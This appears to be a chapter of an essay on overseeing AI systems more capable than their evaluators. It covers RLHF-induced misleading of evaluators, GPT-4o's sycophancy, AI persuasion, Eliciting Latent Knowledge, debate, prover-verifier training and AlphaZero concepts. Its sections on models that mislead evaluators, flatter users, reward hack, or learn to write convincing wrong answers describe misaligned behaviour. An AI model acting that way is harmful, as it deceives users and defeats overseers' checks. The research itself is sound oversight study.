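In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems that weaken this evidence. The reward models were never given the stories, and the software cut the stories so short that the answering model couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Because the models usually lacked the information needed to identify the correct answer, training could reward little except persuasive writing.

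They reran the setting with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories, and its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

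The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary approval training. They show what can happen when training can't reward correctness. A more capable system might be trained with a similar reward if its evaluators couldn't tell which of its answers were right, but unlike the model in the experiment, it might be able to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users has misled people in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to be a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biases in people's preferences can pass into the reward and then into a model's behaviour.

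One proposed remedy is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), an AI model simulates what would happen if a person followed the advice, and evaluators give their ratings after seeing the simulated outcome. The homeowner would rate the advice about her wall after seeing whether the repair held in the simulation. If the simulation is wrong about the repair, her rating will be wrong too.

### Fluent answers and large numbers of claims

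Evaluators can mistake the form of an answer for its quality even when nobody has trained a model to exploit this. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from several language models in three rounds. Fluent language, orderly structure and plausible references hid deeper errors from the evaluators, who often conflated separate criteria such as correctness and relevance. The evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the study can't separate the effect of density from that of the new forms.

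*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

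The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People diagnosing invented diseases had tended to prefer explanations with fewer causes, but in these conversations, groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

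Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The effects on opinion faded, and a follow-up in September 2026 found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Policy proposals don't have right answers in the way factual questions do, so the changes in opinion were not errors of judgement. But people's failure to notice false claims suggests that their approval would be a poor check on a more capable system that made many claims quickly.

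### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system might also know the right answer but give the one its evaluators expect instead. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes how training could produce such a system. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, published the report in December 2021.

In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look normal, but the system's internal model of the vault might represent the theft. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that model.

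Suppose developers add a component called a reporter and train it to answer such questions, using only cases in which people are sure of the truth. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score:

- A direct translator finds where the system represents the diamond and translates this into "yes" or "no".
- A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

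The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever the person's conclusion is right, just as "green" and "grue" agree about every emerald examined so far. When a picture covers the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The developers can't add this case to the training data if they don't know about the theft.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued that the direct translator need not be simpler than the human simulator, so training that favours simplicity may not produce it, even though answering from what the system has learned seems more straightforward than imitating a person. The system may represent the vault in concepts quite unlike human ones, and the reporter then needs a long translation to find anything corresponding to "diamond". Suppose, with invented figures, that simulating a person takes a million bits. A preference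 for short mechanisms favours the direct translator if the system uses human-like concepts and the translation takes 100,000 bits, but it favours the human simulator if the concepts are so foreign that the translation takes ten million. The problem therefore gets worse as the system's understanding moves further from its owner's.

They considered several remedies and described a way in which each might fail.

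| Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Penalise slow reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning takes time | Translating a very large model of the world could take even longer |
| Give evaluators AI assistance, so they can label harder cases | The reporter could learn to simulate a person with that assistance, who could still miss the subtlest theft |
| Check that answers to many questions are consistent | A person's mistaken beliefs about the vault can be consistent too |

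These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The authors wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected a remedy if they could think of any plausible way it could fail. The argument shows that both kinds of reporter could get a perfect score on cases people can check, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces human simulators, or how often.

Researchers can also try to read a system's knowledge directly from its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a version of probing, which looks for a pattern in that activity that separates true statements from false ones. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. It may have failed there because the model didn't know which of its programs were wrong, rather than because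 the model was hiding that knowledge.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests modelling the evaluator's beliefs instead. If developers know that an evaluator approved of the robot hand because she thought it had grasped the ball, they can infer that she wants it to grasp the ball and reward it for actually doing so. The paper acknowledges that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely, and modelling them would be hardest on subjects where the evaluator's mistakes are unfamiliar.

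### Debate as help for a weaker judge

Another approach gives the evaluator a second AI system that looks for mistakes in the first one's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal works only if it is harder to lie in these debates than to refute a lie.

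Suppose a judge wants to know the total of 1,024 invoices but has time to look at only one. One debater says £500,000. The other says this is too high. The judge asks the first debater for separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. If the original total was false and the two new ones add up to it, at least one of them must be false too. The honest debater says which half has a false total, and the judge asks the first debater to split that half again. After ten splits they reach a single invoice that, according to the first debater, is for £1,900. The judge looks at it and sees that it is for £900. By checking one invoice and a few sums, she has learned that the £500,000 total was wrong.

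Irving and colleagues compared this to a result in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can solve problems in the class NP, where the adviser can prove a "yes" answer with a short proof. If the same judge hears a debate between perfect players, the judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

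A complete proof that White can force a win in ten moves from some chess position has to cover every possible reply by Black. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, that means 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. In a debate, one system plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge follows a single game of ten moves by each side. If both play perfectly, White wins that game only if the claim is true. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the result assumes they have unlimited computing power. Later theorists have studied debates between systems with realistic limits.

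The 2018 paper also included a test with handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits without a debate and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal.

### Debates with human and model judges

Some of the best results with language come from experiments in which debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from one adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate raised accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent for people and from 48 to 76 per cent for language models. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, which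 gave the judges an independent check on part of the evidence. Someone judging a more capable system's reasoning may not have such a check.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review later work and call the results mixed. When the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge, judges don't consistently do better with debate than they do answering alone. One study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

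Their own experiments did not use hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and non-expert humans judged the debates. About half of these judges began with a false general belief about the topic, while the models in the table were not assigned a starting belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
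|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate significantly improved the accuracy of individual people, to 57.6 per cent, while the accuracy of another group, who had a single adviser, barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the people who saw debates had started below 50 per cent, so their accuracy would also have risen if the debates had only confused them into guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates and 80 judged the single adviser. With groups that small, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be chance.

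In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by a modest 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3 per cent. With debate, language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges.

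Discussion among judges can lead them to abandon a right answer. Carro and colleagues put three copies of one model on a panel and gave each a true or false belief about the topic. After the debate, models in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. Those with the right answer gave it up in 25.8 per cent of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7 per cent. On panels of different models, those in the minority gave up a right answer in 18.7 per cent of cases and corrected a wrong one in 25.8 per cent, though the difference between the two kinds of panel was clear only with seven judges. This fits Goldman's point that agreement is worth more when people reach it independently.

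Debaters can also exploit judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) collected human judges' written reasons for their decisions. In 196 of these decisions, one debater had used an argument designed to exploit a common bias, and judges sided with that debater 121 times, or 62 per cent. Judges' accuracy varied with the kind of reasoning they relied on, but no kind protected them from the bias.

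Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. They also cite work in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a safety argument based on debate requires a trustworthy judge and must also assume that training works as intended and that debaters can't win with arguments too complicated to refute.

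### Arguments too long to refute

The debate about invoices worked because the honest debater could always tell which half was wrong, but that isn't always possible. In 2020, Beth Barnes and other researchers noticed that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. One example concerns prime numbers.

A dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It could divide the range where the smaller factor could be into 1,000 parts and claim that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims would be false. The honest debater can run a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. If the judge asks the honest debater to name the false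 claim, it has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. It could still win here by showing the judge the quick test, but on a question without such a shortcut, it could lose even though it is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims.
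2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim, and the debaters receive rewards in every round.

For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. These estimates are fair, and together they imply that about one claim is false, so the argument gives the judge no reason to believe that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. The prover therefore no longer benefits from a flaw that the estimator can't find.

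The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Many sound arguments aren't stable. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 37 per cent. If it gives each step a 99.99 per cent chance, the chance that all are correct is 90 per cent. An estimator would have to be extremely precise to tell these cases apart, so an honest prover might be unable to defend a true conclusion that depends on a long chain of steps. A program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but most explanations aren't written in a form that allows this.

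The theory also assumes that the judge decides the final small questions correctly. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that judges who make systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries might reduce this risk.

### Training for legibility

Developers can also train a system to write explanations that the judge can check herself, without a debate. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking them.

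The team then trained a large model against a smaller one that checked its solutions. The large model earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Between rounds, the team retrained the checker to catch the latest wrong solutions. As training went on, people who had taken no part in it became better at judging the helpful solutions.

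The model trained this way solved fewer problems correctly than the one trained only for correctness, a drop the team called a legibility tax. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same procedure taught the model both to be clear and to write convincing wrong answers. Developers would need a way to ensure that the system people use is the helpful one.

Developers might avoid the loss of accuracy by letting one system find the answer and training another to explain it. This would be enough for an arithmetic problem, because a correct derivation proves the answer however the first system found it. But the vault's owner needs to know what the first system's own model represents about the diamond, and a clear explanation from the second system could accurately describe the video instead.

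## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

A chess player can test what she has learned from a more capable system by trying to solve positions she has never seen, whereas the owner of the vault can't test what such a system has told her about the diamond. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In 2018 DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, a conventional chess program that was already far stronger than any grandmaster.

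AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and estimates who will win. The search procedure uses these figures to explore promising lines of play before the program moves. Some of what the network learned is familiar to people. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although it was never trained on human games.

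Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players lack, and tried to teach these to four grandmasters. They reported the study in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), and an earlier version of it in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

### Finding a concept in the network

The network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, the list has 16,384 entries. They treated a concept as a list of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying every entry by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They found the weights in four steps:

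1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rated lower.
3. Require the chosen line to have the higher score at every move, or the lower score if its purpose was to avoid something.
4. Among all the weights that meet these requirements, take those with the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs.

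The first step favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. The two versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, so the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps find the weights v that minimise

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₆₃₈₄|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after move t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after the same move of a worse line. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy this trivially, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two scores.

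Minimising the total size of the weights usually produces a sparse solution, in which most weights are zero. Suppose a layer had only three entries. The chosen line's entries are higher than the worse line's by 2, 0 and 3 after the first move, and by 1, 4 and 3 after the second. If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher after each move, a weight of 1/3 on the third entry alone is enough. Equal weights on all three entries would need to total 3/5, so the method gives the first two entries zero weight.

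Without the sparsity rule, infinitely many sets of weights would fit, because a few lines of play provide far fewer comparisons than there are weights. In the same way, infinitely many tenth-degree curves pass through four points. The rule therefore favors structural simplicity. As with "green" and "grue", how simple a concept is depends on the language used to describe it, because a concept that needs few of this network's entries might need thousands in another network. A sparse concept may still be hard for people to understand, since a single entry can stand for something no player has a word for.

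Schut and colleagues chose the two layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network and counted the independent directions in which the resulting lists varied, as a rough measure of how many concepts the games contain. AlphaZero's games had more directions than the human games in both layers, with 8,269 compared to 7,857 in one and 6,771 compared to 6,544 in the other. The raw positions showed no such difference, so the extra directions aren't simply the result of more varied positions. An extra direction could still reflect an unusual arrangement of pieces rather than a useful idea.

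### Which concepts survived

The search produced many candidate concepts that were useless or already familiar. To remove them, the team first tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained it to imitate the finished version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

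A weak player might improve after studying any good moves, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved significantly less than those trained on positions chosen for a concept. After 50 passes through a small set of positions chosen for one concept, a student reached a level that AlphaZero had needed another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training to reach by itself.

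This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then checked the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each list of weights by combining the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then by combining the same number of main directions from human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave a more accurate result for every number of directions tested. This check removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

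The novelty test compares games, so it can't show that no human player has ever had the same idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex chess concept will be related to known ones, and that describing one in ordinary words will make it sound more familiar than it is.

The filtering also limits what the experiment with grandmasters can show, because the team had already excluded concepts that another network couldn't learn and, according to the 2023 preprint, screened the puzzles before the players saw them. So the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They also don't imply that the other 98 per cent is beyond people, because many of the rejected candidates applied to a single position or described something players already knew. The student network was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design, so what it could learn is an uncertain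 guide to what a person could.

### The grandmasters' scores

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. The team assigned positions to the first or third phase at random and never told the players what the concepts were.

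| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern must have a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. A simple comparison of those two results gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be luck alone, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the published standard error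 were right. One player also accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions.

The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Instead of learning a concept, the players might have just started looking for surprising moves after seeing a dozen surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. A better answer would have been to teach some players with equally surprising positions that illustrated other concepts, much as the team had used random positions to teach some of the student networks.

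A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. A different move of equal strength earned no credit, and a player who matched AlphaZero's move would have earned credit even if the move was a mistake. AlphaZero's results against other programs show that its moves are generally very good, which strongly supports most of the answers but doesn't verify each one.

Even so, testing the grandmasters on new positions is better than asking them whether the lesson made sense. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but an expert could say that about an idea she had misunderstood, and she would be less likely to choose the right move in a new position by accident.

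### One idea in two positions

In one puzzle, the grandmaster had to choose White's ninth move and moved a bishop to e3, which brings out a piece and helps control the centre, as chess teachers recommend. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and AlphaZero then retreats the bishop to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with the same side to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

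The pawn move to h6, which AlphaZero seems to have given Black for free, leaves Black's king exposed. Four moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White gives up nine points for six, but White stands better because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, White's position would be lost.

In a second puzzle illustrating the same concept, the grandmaster also missed AlphaZero's move, a quiet queen to d2. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square if White later advances a pawn to b4. That pawn helps to shelter White's king, and the grandmaster called the advance "not natural". In AlphaZero's line, White gives the pawn away five moves later to open the position.

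It isn't obvious what the bishop move and the queen move have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using short-term tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, but they warn that this may not capture it fully. They also looked for links to known concepts and found that it tends to increase "space", the chess term for the area a player controls. People wrote these descriptions, since AlphaZero supplied only moves, and the players had to work out the reasons themselves.

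The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The improvement may be due to learning, but it could also be chance. Before the lesson, the four players solved a quarter of such puzzles on average, and someone with that success rate would get at least two of four right about 26 per cent of the time. The explanation of the queen move is separate evidence that the player understood that position, since other players can check each of its claims on the board.

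The first puzzle also shows why experts can misjudge how plausible an unfamiliar idea is. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn which concepts belong in which kinds of position, and so overlook a concept where it doesn't usually apply. In another of their examples, most players would capture on the side of the board where Black's king is weak. AlphaZero instead brought its queen back to regroup on the other side, which gave Black more time but was the only way to keep an advantage.

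### Are some explanations beyond people?

The grandmasters may have been able to learn these concepts because the concepts were close to what they already knew. Philosophers disagree about whether other explanations will always be beyond human understanding. In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, but no training will teach it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argued that the human ability to form theories is also a product of biology, and that whatever structure makes it good at some subjects will make it bad at others.

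The philosopher Colin McGinn called this kind of limit cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of that theory. In 1989 he argued that people are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness:

1. People know about consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the workings of the brain.
2. They know about the brain through perception, which doesn't reveal consciousness.
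3. Any concepts they build from one source will not connect it to the other.

Therefore, they can't form the concept that would explain the connection, even though the explanation exists and involves nothing supernatural.

The third premise is the weakest. Physicists formed the concepts of the electron and curved space to explain what they observed, although they could observe neither directly. McGinn replied that people arrive at such concepts by extending what they perceive, so theories about physical observations will only ever introduce more physical things. That may be true of past theories, but it is hard to show that no future concept could be different.

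The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program too.
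3. A more capable thinker can therefore differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with machines.

Therefore, no explanation is beyond people in principle.

The conclusion needs further support, because carrying out the steps of a program is different from understanding what it does. Suppose a beginner worked through AlphaZero's calculations by hand. The network requires more than a billion multiplications to evaluate one position, so at ten seconds each this would take over 300 years. She could get every step right and arrive at AlphaZero's evaluation without knowing why the bishop should go to g5. Similarly, a reader can check each line of a very long proof without understanding why the result is true.

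A grandmaster who sees that a queen sacrifice depends on the pawn at h6 would know at once that the plan fails if the pawn were on h7 instead, whereas a beginner would have to work through the moves again. This is close to the skill that de Regt called understanding. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help them learn what each idea depends on.

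Deutsch doesn't think that following steps amounts to understanding. He thinks people create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and that this ability is as general as a computer's ability to run programs. To him, saying that part of the world is closed to explanation is much the same as appealing to the supernatural. People have often learned to use ideas they can't picture, such as spaces with many dimensions. Chomsky reads the history of physics less optimistically. He argues that after Newton, scientists gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for theories they could understand, because nobody could explain how gravity acts across empty space.

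The dispute therefore depends on whether the ability to form concepts is general or specialised. Experiments like the one with AlphaZero can't settle this, because a success shows only that the player could learn that particular concept, and a failure may be due to poor examples or too little time. Whether an evaluator could understand an explanation in principle also makes little difference to her decision if learning it would take her 300 years.

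### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (May 2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions can't all hold together. This limit depends on the length of an explanation, not on the nature of the mind that receives it.

| Condition | How the theorem measures it |
|---|---|
| The environment is complex | No short program can produce the right outputs from the inputs |
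| The AI system performs well | It gives high probability to the right outputs |
| People can interpret the explanation | The explanation is short |
| The explanation is completely faithful | A fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output, to any precision |

In the theorem, Suzuki and Wang need shortness only as a necessary condition for interpretability, not as a definition of it, because an explanation too long to read can't be interpretable whatever it contains. This applies even to a long but repetitive explanation, since a short one could state the pattern. For example, the weights of a language model are a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour, but even a small model with seven billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight. A person reading day and night gets through about four billion bits a year, so they would need about 14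 years to read the weights.

The central inequality, for an input x and an output y, is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Q(y | x) is the probability the AI system assigns to y given x, and ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, a version of Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant.

This is because a faithful explanation can serve as part of a program that produces y. Someone who has the explanation can calculate Q, then use a code that gives probable outputs short names, so that specifying y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The combined length of the explanation and the encoded y therefore can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces y. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

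The limit is weak for a single question, because a program can always contain the full answer, so C is never much larger than the answer. The limit is stronger when x is a long list of questions and y is the list of right answers. Suppose no program shorter than 10 billion bits can produce the answers, and specifying them given a language model's probabilities still takes 4 billion bits. A completely faithful explanation of the model must then be about 6 billion bits long, which would take a year and a half of continuous reading.

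The theorem reveals little about AlphaZero because C ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. A short program could find the best move in any chess position by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Perfect chess is therefore simple in the theorem's sense. The program that trained AlphaZero, together with the starting value for its random numbers, is a fairly short and completely faithful description of AlphaZero. Anyone able to repeat the training exactly could reproduce every weight, but a player would learn nothing about the bishop move from reading the training program.

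The theorem gives little support to either side of the dispute about cognitive closure. Deutsch could accept it, since he grants that people have limited time and memory. A person also needs much less than a complete account of a system's behavior to understand one of its answers. The reason for the queen sacrifice concerns the pieces on the board, so the grandmaster could learn it without a description of AlphaZero's network.

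Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the task. Another option is a surrogate model, a simpler system that people can fully explain but that performs less well. The theorem sets no limit on explanations that are right in 99 per cent of cases, and they leave that question to future work. The grandmasters' lessons were also partial explanations, made up of a few positions and lines of play that covered a tiny part of what AlphaZero can do.

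A partial explanation can leave out the most important detail, and a person who has only the explanation may not notice. If an explanation of the queen sacrifice mentioned every piece except the pawn on h6, a player who relied on it when the pawn was on h7 would lose. To find such gaps, the evaluator needs test positions chosen by someone who did not write the explanation.

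## Machine proofs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems

A grandmaster can test what she has learned from AlphaZero only one position at a time. Mathematicians have a stronger check, because a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. In the autumn of 2026 they used such programs to check two proofs that AI systems had largely found. One shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The other establishes the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers from 1859. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, including these two. Few mathematicians doubt either result, but they can't yet say much about why either is true.

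### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians have argued since then about proofs that nobody can read.

If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken showed, mostly by hand, that this map must contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer confirmed that if a slightly smaller map can be coloured with four colours, the whole map can be too. The smaller map needs only four, because the whole map is the smallest that needs five. The whole map therefore also needs only four, which is a contradiction. The computing took more than a thousand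 hours, and nobody could have repeated it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of evidence in mathematics:

1. A traditional proof is something a mathematician can survey, meaning that she can read it through and see that each step follows.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. Mathematicians accept that part because they trust the machine and its program, and their reasons for trusting them come from experience.

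Therefore, they know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know their results.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not what makes it a proof. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary proofs also rely on experience. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on her eyesight, memory and record of getting sums right.

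Surveying a proof doesn't guarantee that it is right, either. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993 to great applause, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took him another year to repair. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

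These replies are convincing about certainty. A calculation that several teams have repeated with different programs can be more reliable than a long argument that two referees have read. But a reader who surveys a good proof often learns why the theorem is true, and nobody learned that from the computer's thousand hours of calculation. Later mathematicians found a shorter proof, which also needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in which a general-purpose program checked every step. The theorem became more certain because nobody had to trust Appel and Haken's own code, but it was no easier to understand.

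### What Lean checks

Lean, the program mathematicians used in 2026, does the same job as Gonthier's. It is a language for writing formal proofs, and Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended. Many mathematicians adopted it later. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that in 2021 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, asked Lean's users to check a difficult new proof of his, and they confirmed it.

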